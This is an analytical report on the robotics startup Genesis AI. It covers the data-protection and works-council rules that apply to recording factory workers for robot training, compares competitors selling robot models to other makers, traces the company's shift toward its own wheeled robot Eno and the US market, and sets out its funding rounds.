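The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data that an organisation handles in the course of its activities in the EU, wherever the people concerned live. If Genesis AI's French company helps decide why and how to record workers, a worker in India could therefore have the same GDPR rights as one in Lyon.

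A glove recording is personal data if somebody can link it to the worker, even if a number replaces the worker's name, as long as a key matching numbers to names exists. The headset camera raises more problems because it also films colleagues, screens and conversations. The employer and Genesis AI would have to tell everyone concerned what they record, why, and how long they will keep it. They should also collect no more than they need, for instance by blurring faces. They would almost certainly have to assess the risks to employees before recording them systematically. They would also need a recognised legal basis for sending the recordings to California.

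They also need a legal ground for the recording itself. Consent is one possible ground, but it must be freely given, and an employee may fear the consequences of refusing. In 2020 guidance, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that employers should not rely on consent for most data processing at work. Workers can also withdraw consent at any time. Genesis AI could then delete the recording, but removing its influence from a trained model is much harder.

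The main alternative is "legitimate interest", which requires the company to show that its need for the data outweighs the effect on the worker. Training a robot is probably a legitimate aim. The balance is harder to defend if the robot may take over the worker's job, or if the employer could also use the recordings to see who works slowly. An AI system intended to evaluate workers' performance would itself be high-risk under the AI Act, and the duties for such systems apply from 2 December 2027.

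### Works councils and unions

National employment law adds a collective step, and it differs between the three countries where Genesis AI reported advanced talks.

In Germany, an employer with a works council needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this rule even if the employer does not intend to monitor anyone, so it would almost certainly cover the gloves and cameras. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. The works council can also bring in an expert at the employer's expense when it has to assess AI.

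In France, an employer with at least 50 staff has to consult its social and economic committee before it introduces new technology or ways of monitoring employees. The committee cannot veto the plan, but in February 2025 a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend AI tools that it had begun to pilot before the consultation was over. A customer that started glove recording as a trial before its own consultation ended could face a similar order.

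Italian law lets employers use equipment that could monitor workers remotely only if it serves organisational or production needs, safety, or the protection of company property. The employer also needs an agreement with union representatives or, failing that, permission from the labour inspectorate. Workers' individual consent cannot replace either. Tools that people need for their job are exempt, but a glove that only records would be unlikely to qualify. A union could question whether training another company's model is a production need of the factory.

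### Recording people during normal work

One reason to record people on the job is that experienced workers handle real parts at full speed and correct real mistakes, which actors in a studio would struggle to imitate. Recording on the job is also much cheaper. At €30 an hour, paying people solely to record 200,000 hours would cost €6 million. If they record while making harnesses, their employer is already paying those wages.

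This saving also leads to the main objection, which is that workers may get nothing for providing something valuable that could help replace them. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a textile factory in Karur, in southern India, where staff handed out cameras and smart glasses to record workers for robot training. The project has no reported connection with Genesis AI. Shoba Kirubakaran packs aprons there nine hours a day, six days a week, for $90 a month, or less than 40 cents an hour. She had worn a camera three times and learned its purpose only from the reporter. "Nobody told me anything about it," she said. A video of similar scenes had already caused a public outcry in India in April.

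Some companies pay people to make recordings. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports on Memories.ai, a startup that uses gig workers with cameras and says its customers include three frontier AI labs. These workers at least know that recording is the job, and can turn it down without losing another one. But few of them have the equipment at home to record factory work such as wiring-harness assembly.

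In the two Reuters articles, neither Zhou nor Gervet says whether the glove wearers consented, what they know about the purpose, or whether they are paid extra. The company could afford extra pay, since a bonus of €2 an hour for 200,000 hours would cost €400,000, less than a thousandth of what it raised in November.

The problem is smaller for a European customer than the headline numbers suggest. Zhou says a complex skill needs only a few hours of human data, so a plant could ask a handful of volunteers to record at a separate bench, out of sight of their colleagues. It would still have to involve the works council or the union, and should do so while choosing the task, because those talks could easily take longer than the recording.

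## Who else sells models that run other firms' robots?

Skild AI (2026), a larger competitor based in Pittsburgh, announced in March 2026 that it was working with ABB Robotics and Universal Robots to build its model into their machines. That was seven weeks before Genesis AI told Reuters that its own model could run other makers' robots. Physical Intelligence and Generalist, both based in California, also offer models for other firms' robots. Nvidia, Google and the video-generation company Runway supply models too, without requiring customers to buy a robot from them.

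These companies earn their money in different ways, which affects a factory at least as much as their models' scores do. Most contracts are private, so the table shows what each arrangement would normally mean for a customer:

| What the company sells | Who earns the money | Who gets the data | Who bears the cost of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model for many makers' robots (Skild AI, Physical Intelligence, Generalist) | The model company charges for the model, and the robot maker and integrator charge separately | Usually the model company, from many kinds of robot | Mostly the factory, unless another firm guarantees the result |
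| A model tied to the seller's own robot (Figure, Agility, Genesis AI with Eno) | One company | That company, but only from its own robots | The seller for repairs, the factory for lost production |
| Free weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (Runway, Nvidia) | Chip makers, cloud companies and whoever adapts the model | Whoever runs the robot | The factory or its integrator |
| A robot with the maker's own or a bought-in model (ABB with Skild AI) | The robot maker, which may pay a model company | Depends on the contract between the two | The robot maker is more likely to answer for the whole machine |

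### Skild AI

Skild AI has reported by far the most business of the companies that sell models for other firms' robots. Skild AI's *The Hidden Pillar of Robotics* reports revenue at an annual rate of $100 million in September 2026, ten months after its first commercial deployment, and more than 60 paying customers. Popa (2026), in *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain*, adds that the software runs on hundreds of robots and that only eight companies used it earlier in the year.

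Skild AI has not announced a price, but these figures allow a rough estimate. If "hundreds" means 500 robots, customers pay about $200,000 a year for each one. Even with 999 robots, they would pay just over $100,000 a year for each, which is more than the €60,000 or so that a whole Neura robot might cost Schaeffler. Customers are presumably paying for a lot besides a software licence, such as engineering, pilot projects or equipment.

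The dates also support this. Ten months before September 2026 is November 2025, but The Next Web's *The “GPT moment” for robots is already here* (2026) reports roughly $30 million of revenue in under six months of 2025. Some of that revenue probably came from development work before any robot went into regular service.

The best-documented factory job is at Nvidia's plant in Houston, where Skild AI and the electronics manufacturer Foxconn are introducing two-armed robots to assemble Nvidia's Blackwell computer systems. The work changes with every product cycle, so conventional robots would need reprogramming each time. Skild AI's co-founder Abhinav Gupta says an earlier model needed three days of data collection to reach 95% accuracy, while the new one, S1, needed three hours and now reaches 98.9% (Crow, 2026, *Skild AI plans real-world deployment of its S1 general-purpose robot brain*).

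Gupta did not define "accuracy". If it means the share of cycles that succeed, a robot at 98.9% would fail 11 times in a shift of 1,000 cycles. At the costs assumed earlier for a harness line, the robot would save about €218 a shift if the next station had a reserve of parts, but lose about €112 if every failure stopped the line. So S1 is close to being useful on a main line. Genesis AI has published no comparable figure from a factory.

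Nvidia is a customer of Skild AI but also has a financial interest in it. Nvidia invested in the company in January and supplied the computers on which Skild AI built S1. The Houston result comes from a customer test of S1, which is not yet on general release. Gupta expects it to be ready for installation in 2027.

S1 can also learn a job from one video of a person doing it. The model takes the video as input alongside the camera images, and its weights don't change, an approach called in-context learning. If a supplier changes a part, an operator can record a new video instead of waiting for engineers to fine-tune the model. Skild AI reports 96% success on tasks in the training data and 66% on tasks outside it. It estimates that one video is worth about 380 ordinary training examples.

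Of Skild AI's customers, Sumitomo Wiring Systems, a large Japanese maker of wire harnesses, is the most worrying for Genesis AI. Skild AI and Sumitomo are "working towards" using S1 for harness-making steps that people had considered impossible to automate. The wording suggests that no robot is in production there yet. But Genesis AI chose wire harnessing as its showcase for factories, and Skild AI, which has far more revenue, already has a named customer for it.

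Sacra, a research firm that profiles private companies, reports that performance data from each Skild AI deployment goes into a shared model that serves all its customers. A harness maker might therefore help train a competitor's robots.

### Physical Intelligence

On 13 October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a service to outside developers. It works through an API, a connection that lets a customer's software use a model on the supplier's computers. Physical Intelligence also provides the computers for fine-tuning, according to its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). The model normally stays in the cloud and sends commands to the robot over the internet. Some early users had trouble with their network connections, which a factory would have to plan for.

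The early applications vary widely. Actor, a company that automates heavy machinery, has a wheel loader in Utah that fills a dump truck with nobody in the cab. After four days of work with the API, Almond had its two-armed robot, Axol, smoothing the edges of spacers that go into more Axols. Business Insider reported in June that Physical Intelligence was developing a custom model for Robot.com, a delivery-robot company that had placed nearly 40 of its new wheeled robots with about a dozen customers.

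The announcement does not include a price. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Physical Intelligence had no revenue in late October but was negotiating a valuation of about $20 billion. That would value it well above Skild AI, which was worth $14 billion in January, and investors are evidently betting on the quality of its model.

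With an API, the customer has to turn the model into a working station and bears most of the cost if it fails. A rental company can take on part of that risk. Formic, which rents robots to American factories, was one of the early users of Physical Intelligence's API. Its chief executive, Saman Farid, calls building a capable robot and building a productive one "two very different challenges" (Dina, 2026, *Formic raises $50M to move factory robots beyond single tasks*). If a rented robot keeps stopping, Formic has to fix it or risk losing the customer, while Physical Intelligence may still collect its fee for the model.

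### Generalist

Generalist buys ordinary robot arms and adapts its own model to each customer's work. In a typical project, according to Sacra's *Generalist*, the company rebuilds the customer's job in its own workshop with the customer's parts, trains the model there and tests it before installation. Generalist has not published its terms, but Sacra guesses that customers will pay a pilot fee and then sign a deployment contract.

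Generalist's model GEN-1 learned from more than 500,000 hours of physical activity, including recordings from wearable devices on people. Genesis AI had a little over 200,000 hours in May, so its collection was not the largest, and its way of gathering data was not unique. Generalist reports that with an hour of robot data per task, GEN-1 averaged 99% on a set of simple tasks, compared with 64% for earlier models. It adds that the model cannot solve every task.

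GEN-1 also packed blocks 1,800 times in a row without help. By the same calculation as for the acceptance tests, that run is good evidence of a success rate above 99.8%. It folded boxes for more than 200 cycles, which is good evidence only of a rate above about 98.5%. Elite Robots, whose arms Generalist used, credits some of this reliability to its hardware, which it rates at 100,000 hours between failures.

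In August Generalist released GEN-1.5, which, like S1, can copy a task from one example. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* gives an average success rate of 59% over ten tasks. Brief fine-tuning on five minutes of data raised it to 83%. The companies chose their own tasks, so their results don't make a fair ranking, but they do give an idea of how much data a customer would need:

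| Model and test | Data for the task | Reported success |
|---|---|---|
| GEN-1.5, ten tasks | One demonstration | 59% |
| S1, tasks missing from its training | One video | 66% |
| GEN-1.5, ten tasks | 5 minutes | 83% |
| GENE-26.5, many individual steps | Usually under 1 hour on the robot | 90–95% |
| GEN-1, selected simple tasks | 1 hour on the robot | 99% |
| S1, Nvidia's factory | 3 hours | 98.9% |

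A robot that fails a third of the time is no use on a production line, even if learning from one example makes a good demonstration. For now, factories should expect to provide an hour or more of data for each job.

Generalist raised $400 million in June at a $2 billion valuation (Dotson, 2026, *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence*). Two months later, Le Monde Informatique's *Generalist lève 200 M$ pour accélérer les cerveaux dans la robotique* reported that it had raised about $200 million more. Generalist has showcased jobs including kitting car parts and packing phones, but neither its announcements nor Sacra's profile names a factory that uses the model in production.

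### Nvidia, Google and free models

Nvidia gives away robot models, including GR00T, because it earns its money from the chips that train and run them. Nvidia's *Beyond VLAs* recommends another open model, Cosmos 3, as a starting point for robot control. Cosmos 3 was trained on 348 million videos of real motion but only 8 million samples of actions, so a developer still has to train it to move a particular robot. Nvidia has also invested in two competitors, Skild AI and Generalist, so it can profit from their success as well as from its own models.

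Google could do something similar with its cloud business. Sacra notes that developers can use Gemini Robotics through an API, so Google doesn't need to win each factory contract itself. In January 2026, Boston Dynamics announced it would work with Google DeepMind to put these models on its Atlas humanoid. Google also owns Intrinsic, which makes software for industrial robots. In September, Wheatley (2026) reported in *Google's robotics unit Intrinsic open-sources its foundational infrastructure for intelligent robots* that Intrinsic was releasing its basic software for anyone to use.

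Runway went further with Praxis-1, which it released on 11 November. According to Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026), the licence covers the weights and fine-tuning code and allows commercial use. Praxis-1 is a world action model, which predicts both how the scene will look and what the robot should do. Runway trained it mainly on video. Before the release, three companies tried it on a legged humanoid, a six-joint industrial arm and a two-armed warehouse robot.

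Praxis-1 completed 46.2% of 1,200 attempts on RoboLab-120, an Nvidia benchmark, compared with 28.0% for π0.5, an older model that Physical Intelligence also released free. The comparison leaves out Physical Intelligence's newest models. Praxis-1 still failed more than half the time, so it would need a lot of fine-tuning before a factory could use it. Runway can earn money from that work because it has a team for companies planning a deployment.

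A free model suits a customer that wants to keep its data private, because the customer can train and run the model on its own computers. The customer can also keep using the same version if the supplier goes out of business. But the customer or its integrator has to adapt the model, and no supplier has promised that the robot will work.

Free models also limit what other companies can charge. Ultra, the company with the two-armed warehouse robot, has worked with both Physical Intelligence and Runway. If robot companies can try several models on the same machine, Genesis AI will have to show that GENE-26.5 is worth paying for.

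### ABB, KUKA, Fanuc and Yaskawa

The large robot makers have advantages that no startup can match quickly. They supply the controllers, already sell to the factories and have technicians who can repair a robot the same week. If ABB sells an arm with a model inside, the customer can hold one company responsible for both.

ABB is buying at least part of this technology from another company. In the March announcement, Marc Segura, the head of ABB Robotics, presented Skild AI's model as a way to help customers automate more complex jobs. Neither ABB nor Universal Robots described its arrangement as exclusive, and Physical Intelligence has used Universal Robots arms in its own research. But SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, agreed in October 2025 to buy ABB's robotics business for about $5.4 billion and led Skild AI's funding round the following January. Genesis AI would therefore have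 a hard time displacing Skild AI at ABB.

ABB also knows the risk of relying on an outside supplier. In 2020 it formed a partnership with Covariant, which made AI software for picking goods in warehouses. Amazon later took over Covariant's team and models for its own use, so Covariant now mostly serves Amazon.

The other three look more open to a company like Genesis AI:

- Fanuc announced work with Nvidia in December 2025 on AI for its robots. It also published a driver for ROS 2, a widely used set of open-source robot software, which makes it easier for outsiders to control its arms.
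- Yaskawa launched the Motoman Next in 2023, a robot with an Nvidia-based computer beside the normal controller. Other companies can write AI software for it, so in principle it could run a model like GENE-26.5.
- KUKA, which belongs to the Chinese appliance maker Midea, has worked with Microsoft on an assistant that turns written instructions into robot code. This speeds up programming, but the robot still follows a stored program.

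All three could become customers or partners. They could also wait a year or two, then adapt a free model and sell it with their own robot arms. Genesis AI's best protection would be skills the free models lack, especially delicate finger work, but most of these makers' robots have simple grippers.

### Linkerbot and other makers of hands

Linkerbot, the Chinese company that Reuters compared with Genesis AI, competes mainly with the Genesis hand. It sells dexterous hands separately, so a factory can keep its arm and choose its own software. A customer could put a Linkerbot hand on a Yaskawa arm, download Praxis-1 and pay an integrator to combine them. The customer would still need to train the model to use the fingers, whereas Genesis AI designed its glove, hand and model to avoid much of that work.

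A supplier of robot hands, such as Linkerbot, gets paid even if the finished robot does little. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), Linkerbot's founder, Alex Zhou, told Bloomberg in October that about 20,000 humanoid robots were installed worldwide in 2025 but only a few thousand were working. He said customers had bought most of the others for entertainment. His estimate is more believable because Linkerbot would benefit from a higher one.

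### The case for specialising in the model

The strongest reason to sell only a model is that the model can learn from many kinds of robot. Gupta argues that no single task or machine produces enough data, so Skild AI collects it "from everywhere". A factory can also keep the robot arms it already has, and the model company doesn't have to build a production plant or guess which type of robot will sell.

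Physical Intelligence also argues that automating a warehouse, a building site or an operating theatre takes an entire company's effort, and that few such companies could also afford to develop a foundation model. It says a shared model lets each company concentrate on its own industry.

Researchers disagree about how much data from deployed robots improves a model. A robot that already opens one type of bottle reliably learns little from opening it another thousand times. Skild AI accepts this but argues that data from many different jobs still improves the general model, which then makes the next job easier. If so, data from 60 customers with different tasks would help the model more than data from a thousand robots that all move the same boxes.

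In practice, "model-only" companies do much more than train models. Generalist employs robot technicians, and Sacra expects Generalist's profit margins to be low by software standards for some time. Skild AI acquired a warehouse-robot business from Zebra, an American maker of barcode scanners. Skild also spent a week getting a robot to cook its first egg and two months making it work reliably with different eggs and equipment, and someone has to do that reliability work for every customer.

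### The case for building everything

A company that also makes the robot can design the hand, sensors and controller around what the model needs. Sacra sees this as a risk to Generalist, because the best dexterity may require touch sensors or palm cameras that standard arms don't have. Genesis AI reports that its controller cut the arm's tracking error by a factor of ten, which supports this view.

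The customer also has only one company to call when something goes wrong. The maker can require every robot to send back data in the same format, which avoids much of the data cleaning that the Qwen team had to do.

Figure, a Californian humanoid maker, has evidence that its recordings of human behaviour work well for training robots built to resemble people. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that Figure's robots completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, while a version trained without those recordings completed 9%. This supports Genesis AI's emphasis on human data, but both versions ran on the same kind of robot, so the test doesn't show that a company has to make its own robots.

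The main argument against building everything is the cost. The company has to pay for factories, spare parts and repairs before it knows whether customers want the machine. A factory that buys the robot also depends on one supplier for all of it. Genesis AI took this approach with Eno, though Eno's wheels make it simpler to build than a robot that walks.

### Results in factories so far

Model companies bring in more revenue than companies that make both the robots and the software, but only because of Skild AI. Agility Robotics, which makes both its humanoid and the software, earned $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and sold no robots in that time. At its September rate, Skild AI would take in that much in about 15 hours. Agility has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, or $300,000 each, but delivery starts in 2027 and the customer is a related party, meaning it has close ties to Agility.

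Other full-stack companies have done better in factories. Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, over about 1,250 hours. That work is useful, but narrower than making a harness. SiliconANGLE's *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35B valuation to bring human-like robots into factories* (2026) reported that Humanoid, the British company with the Schaeffler contract, raised $152 million in July. Humanoid will have robots in live production at Schaeffler if its first phase goes to plan.

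Physical Intelligence's lack of revenue suggests that a good model for many robots doesn't bring in customers by itself. Skild AI seems to have pulled ahead by helping customers put robots to work and by reaching them through established robot makers. A full-stack company could partly copy this approach. Skild also started selling earlier.

Sumitomo Wiring Systems may provide the clearest test of the argument for human-like hands. If S1 can make harnesses there with ordinary grippers, cable work will no longer be a strong reason to buy a Genesis hand. If it can't, Genesis AI will have a much better case for selling the hand and the model together.

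## What has become of the plan since May?

Since May, Genesis AI has mostly promoted its own wheeled robot, Eno. The company doesn't seem to have withdrawn its claim that GENE-26.5 can run other makers' robots, but it left the claim out of its June announcements, and Reuters' November report on its plans didn't mention it either. The company's first market has also changed from Europe to the United States.

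| Date | What Genesis AI presented | Robots it would run on | First market |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A universal model and a "horizontal robotics platform" | Any robot | Not specified |
| 6 May 2026 | GENE-26.5, a robotic hand and a data glove | A range of robots, including other makers' | Europe |
| 16 June 2026 | Eno, controlled by GENE | Eno, with other Genesis robots to follow | LG's American operations |
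| 17 November 2026 | More Eno robots and a wider rollout in 2027 | Eno | The United States |

### The platform promised in 2025

In July 2025 Genesis AI planned to release parts of its model and data engine, and expected developers, researchers and partners to build on them. Temkin (2025), in *Genesis AI launches with $105M seed funding from Eclipse, Khosla*, described the goal as a model for "all kinds of robots". A maker of robot arms could presumably have trained the model further on its own arms and sold the two together. Genesis AI did not say which parts it would charge for.

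At that time the company expected simulation to supply much of its training data, alongside recordings from real robots. Simulation suits a platform for many makes of robot, because an engineer can load a digital copy of a KUKA arm and generate training data without buying a real one. By May 2026 the company relied mainly on recordings of people and used its simulator mostly for tests. Those recordings suit robots with human-like hands, which few factories own, so this change gave Genesis AI a strong reason to make its own hardware, probably long before it had any to show.

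Zhou has also described the company's goal differently over time. "The model has always been the goal," Zhou said in May, according to TechCrunch's *Khosla-backed robotics startup Genesis AI has gone full-stack, demo shows*. In the November announcement that Dina quotes, Zhou said the company was working to build "the world's best general-purpose robot". The two goals are compatible, since a good robot needs a good model, but only the goal of building a model would lead naturally to a product for other makers' machines.

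The company has carried out part of its open-source promise. Voss describes the Genesis World simulator as open source but does not describe GENE-26.5 that way. The Next Web's *Genesis AI is in talks to raise about $500m* (2026), published in July, likewise mentions only a plan to open parts of the simulation software. Without the model's weights, a robot maker or integrator needs Genesis AI's help to adapt GENE-26.5 to a new arm.

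There was always a commercial argument for going beyond existing robots. In the 2025 announcement, Charly Mwangi, a partner at the investment firm Eclipse, said that even the most automated industries rarely have more than one robot for every 30 people. At that ratio, a factory with 300 workers has ten robots, and better software for those ten would leave most of the manual work unchanged. The factory would need new machines to automate that work.

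### Eno and the reasons for its design

Eno has two arms with human-sized hands, each with 20 degrees of freedom. Its body is a column of three flat segments on a rotating wheeled base. Marchandon and Sterling compare the segments to oversized playing cards. The column unfolds to roughly human height when the robot works. The robot folds to about the size of a checked suitcase, according to Genesis AI's *Eno*, the company's home page as of September.

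The company chose wheels because most industrial customers have flat floors, Sun told Marchandon and Lo Nostro in *French startup bets on non-humanoid design in crowded AI robot race*. Sun added that legs would make sense only for uses such as climbing stairs. A wheeled robot also doesn't have to keep adjusting its balance. The folding column replaces some of the bending and stretching a person does to reach a low or high shelf.

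Zhou told Reuters that Eno has no head because its brain wouldn't be there anyway. A humanoid's head usually carries cameras, but designers can put those elsewhere. Genesis AI plans to offer an optional screen that shows what the robot is about to do and why, so people nearby can anticipate its movements.

The hands are the most human part of the design. Genesis AI explains in *Meet Eno* (2026) that they let the robot use tools and objects made for people. They also suit the company's glove recordings.

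GENE moved to new hardware with Eno. In May the model ran on a different hand and on arms from an outside supplier. Eno's hands fit the description of Genesis Hand 1.0. Its arms are probably the company's own too, since Marchandon and Sterling report that Genesis AI designs its actuators, motors and gearboxes. If so, the company has stopped using the only arms from another maker that it is known to have run with GENE-26.5.

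*Meet Eno* does not compare GENE's results before and after the move, so outsiders still can't judge how easily the model adapts to a different body.

Instead, the company makes larger claims about what its robot, Eno, can do. Given a general goal, such as keeping a production line stocked, Eno is meant to plan the steps, remember what it has done and adjust when conditions change. The picture in The Robot Report's *Genesis AI launches Eno general-purpose robot* (2026) shows a simpler job, moving boxes in a warehouse in Sunnyvale, California. Voss noted in November that Genesis AI had not published independent validation of how well its system handles new tasks.

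Sun told Marchandon and Lo Nostro in June that Genesis AI had already built dozens of units and would increase production in the second half of the year. The company planned to start placing robots with selected customers by the end of 2026. Factories, warehouses and laboratories would come first, then hotels and hospitals, and later homes and outdoor work.

### The agreement with LG CNS

On the day it unveiled Eno, Genesis AI announced a partnership with LG CNS, a South Korean integrator. The companies plan to assess the robot for manufacturing and logistics, first at LG's US operations and with LG CNS's other American customers, and possibly later in other countries.

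The partners want their pilot to produce a standard procedure for documenting a job, collecting data, training the model further and checking the result. If the pilot succeeds, LG CNS can repeat the procedure at other sites. That would help Genesis AI, because it is too small to send its own engineers to every factory.

However, this is an agreement to test Eno, and Genesis AI did not announce an order, a price or a number of robots. LG CNS's chief technology officer, Park Sang-yeop, described the firm's role as finding innovative technologies and helping customers apply them at scale (Shin, 2026, *LG CNS to Develop Commercial Model for General-Purpose Robots with Genesis AI*). An integrator in that role will naturally try several suppliers.

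Edaily reported in June that LG CNS would use wheeled humanoids from Dexmate, an American company in which it has invested, for a logistics pilot. According to Nvidia, LG CNS is also building Nvidia's GR00T model into its own platform for industrial robots, PhysicalWorks. So LG CNS is working on something close to the horizontal platform that Genesis AI promised in 2025, with at least one other company's model in it.

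LG's electronics company planned to put its own wheeled robot, CLOiD, on a washing-machine line in Tennessee by the end of 2026 (박, 2026, *LG·엔비디아 휴머노이드 내년 1분기 출격…美공장에 투입*). Eno may therefore have to compete with CLOiD for work in LG's factories.

The same article reports that LG is developing a two-legged humanoid and intends to unveil it in the first quarter of 2027. LG companies will supply the actuators, sensors and batteries, and the robot's model will be based on Nvidia's GR00T. A robot maker that needs a model is the kind of customer Genesis AI would want for GENE, but LG signed its agreement with Nvidia in August, two months after the Genesis partnership began.

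LG's reasons may have been unrelated to GENE's quality. Nvidia also supplies the robot's onboard computer, and the agreement also covers data centres and vehicles. Genesis AI may not have offered its model separately from its robot. Still, LG knew Genesis AI well enough to test that company's robot, and it chose another model for the LG robot.

서 (2026), in *삼성이 투자하고 LG가 키운다…피지컬 AI 유망주에 동반 러브콜*, reported on 26 November that Samsung too was courting Genesis AI. Either group could eventually license GENE for its own robot, but so far LG's reported connection is a trial of Eno and Samsung's is an investment.

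### America before Europe

On 17 November Zhou told Marchandon and Sterling that Genesis AI would initially prioritize the United States. It planned to use American suppliers and contract manufacturers and to find American customers before expanding more broadly in Europe. The company was testing a small number of robots with customers and expected a wider rollout in 2027.

The rollout may have been on schedule, since in June the company had promised only "targeted" deployments by the end of 2026, and a few trial robots could count as those. But a trial is a much smaller commitment than the several-year engagements Sun described in May, and Marchandon and Sterling do not report whether any of the customers were paying. In *Genesis AI*, Colinmaire (2026) describes the company as moving from development to commercial deployment, so at least part of its business had yet to start.

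Zhou's order of priorities conflicts with Gervet's statement in May that the company was prioritising Europe as a market. Zhou's statement is the better guide to what the company will do next, because it is more recent and comes from the chief executive. Gervet also said the company was prioritising Europe for its talent. That and Zhou's priorities can both hold, since engineers in Paris can develop a robot for a factory in Texas. In July, The Next Web counted around 60 employees, split about evenly between Europe and the United States, and reported a recent expansion into London.

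The shift was visible well before November. On 27 May the company was still building up its European business and announced that it had hired Soulé to lead that business. Less than three weeks later, its first announced project with a named integrator was to start in the United States. The company may have intended to pursue both markets at once, then found that it could start sooner in the United States.

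Marchandon and Sterling don't give Zhou's reasons, but some are easy to guess. Robot installations were rising in the United States and falling in Germany, France and Italy. LG's operations gave Genesis AI somewhere to test Eno, and an American supply chain would keep replacement parts close to the first robots. Being close matters more for a company that sells machines, because someone has to visit the plant to repair a broken finger, than for one that sells a model, which could serve a plant near Turin from California.

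The outcome of the advanced talks in France, Germany and Italy is unclear. Marchandon and Sterling name only one customer or deployment partner, LG CNS, as does EconoTimes' *Genesis AI Raises $500 Million to Expand Its Robot Business* (2026). Neither article identifies a European customer or a robot maker that uses GENE. Some of the unnamed test customers could be European, and a plan to expand "more broadly" in Europe later does not rule out a few early projects there. The talks could also have stalled, or the customers could be waiting for Eno.

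### Dropped, or kept in reserve?

Genesis AI's silence about other makers' robots may mean that it has dropped the plan in favour of Eno, or that it still intends to offer GENE for other machines once its own robot is in production.

Genesis AI's website supports the first explanation. In September, customers could use the home page to join a waitlist for Eno and describe how they would use it. The page called GENE-26.5 the "brains of our operation" and repeated the aim of handling new tasks and environments. There was no list of compatible robots, and no way for a factory that already owned ABB arms to order the model for them.

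Zhou's statement at the Eno launch supports the same conclusion. According to The Robot Report, Zhou called "a single, comprehensive system" part of the only path to a robot that can deliver real value. Taken literally, this means that putting GENE on another company's arm can't deliver real value. Executives tend to exaggerate at launches, but a sales team would still find it awkward to offer a factory something the chief executive had just dismissed.

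The company has also changed what it means by "universal". In 2025 the word described a single model that would run many kinds of robot. In the LG CNS announcement, Genesis AI describes an "AI plus hardware universal platform" for complex physical tasks in any environment, which gives the customer one robot for many jobs.

With about 60 employees in July, Genesis AI also had good reason to concentrate its efforts. It had to develop a model, a robot, hands, gloves and a simulator, and find customers. For example, if each project with another maker's arms needed three engineers to connect the controller, record data and fine-tune the model, ten projects would have occupied half the company. The money raised in November will pay for more people, but the company's stated plans for it cover Eno, data collection, training and better handling of objects.

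The Next Web's July article, published more than five weeks after the Eno launch, gives the clearest support for the second explanation. It describes Genesis AI as selling "software rather than steel" and GENE-26.5 as a shared brain for different machines. If that description came from the company, Genesis AI had not dropped the plan by late July.

But the article is weak evidence. The description is the outlet's own, and Genesis AI had not confirmed the fundraising talks the article was about. Parts of it also look out of date. It reports that the model trained partly on synthetic data, but Genesis AI said in its May technical post that it had kept simulated data out of pre-training. The article also warns readers not to confuse the company with the open-source Genesis simulator, although the simulator came from the founders' own group. The article may combine the 2025 announcement with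 more recent news.

*Meet Eno* gives a better reason to think the plan could return: Genesis AI is developing "additional embodiments" as part of its product roadmap. GENE will therefore have to work on several bodies, even if the company makes all of them. If the next one had a simple gripper or a fixed arm, the engineers would face some of the same problems as on a customer's robot. But they would still control the motors and sensors themselves, so success would not prove that GENE could work through a Fanuc controller.

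Genesis AI has also kept GENE as a separate product name and apparently hasn't replaced GENE-26.5. Its June announcements mention only "GENE", so Eno may run a newer, unnamed version. Either way, the company could still license the model without renaming or redesigning its main product.

A sudden change of plan between May and June is unlikely. Genesis AI had dozens of robots by 16 June, so it must have settled most of the design well before 6 May. It therefore knew it would soon unveil its own robot when it told Reuters that the model could run other companies' machines. It may have meant to offer both, or it may have been describing something the model could do in principle, without a product in mind. The second possibility would explain why the claim was missing from its own press release that day.

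Genesis AI has probably put the plan aside without formally dropping it. The production money, waitlist and announced customer trials are for Eno, and the company has not named a customer or a robot for the model meant to run other makers' machines. It could revive the plan quickly if a large robot maker asked, since GENE already exists and a partner could pay for the adaptation. But a factory that wants a model for its existing arms in 2027 has little reason to wait for Genesis AI, because Skild AI and Physical Intelligence are already working with other companies' robots.

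Eno could still be useful to a factory that wants to keep its old robots. In *Meet Eno*, Genesis AI suggests that the robot could keep production lines stocked and coordinate with other machines. It could place parts in front of an existing welding robot and take away the finished pieces, while the welding robot followed its stored program. GENE would not need to control the welding robot, and the factory would not have to replace that robot's controller. But the factory would have to buy an Eno, and the appeal of the May claim was that it might not need a new robot.

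## Who finances Genesis AI, and what is Eric Schmidt's part?

Genesis AI has announced $605 million of funding in two rounds, according to Gasgoo's *Seeds* (2026). Two American venture-capital firms, Khosla Ventures and Eclipse, co-led both rounds. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, invested in both as an individual. The company has quoted his praise in two product announcements, but it hasn't disclosed how much he invested or what share he owns.

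| | July 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $105 million | $500 million |
| Valuation, including the new money | Not disclosed | $3.5 billion |
| Leaders | Khosla Ventures, Eclipse | Khosla Ventures, Eclipse, Premji Invest |
| Other firms | Bpifrance, HSG, Alven, Eurazeo, Northzone, Fly Ventures and three smaller French investors | Bpifrance, HSG, Durable Capital Partners, accounts advised by T. Rowe Price, and Nvidia, AMD, Samsung, Ericsson and Zoom through their venture arms |
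| Individuals | Eric Schmidt, Xavier Niel | Eric Schmidt, Xavier Niel, Eric Yuan, Jerry Yang, Zach Kirkhorn |

Niel is a French telecoms billionaire, Yuan runs Zoom, Yang co-founded Yahoo, and Kirkhorn was Tesla's finance chief. In its May press release, Genesis AI also named the MIT roboticist Daniela Rus and the computer-vision researcher Vladlen Koltun as backers.

### The first $105 million

Pratty and Leprince-Ringuet (2025), in *Ex-Mistral employee seeks $80m for stealth AI startup*, reported in February 2025 that Genesis AI was trying to raise $80 million in its first round. Sifted, which published their article, later put the figure at $85 million or more. On 1 July, Genesis AI announced that it had raised $105 million, almost $5 million for each employee.

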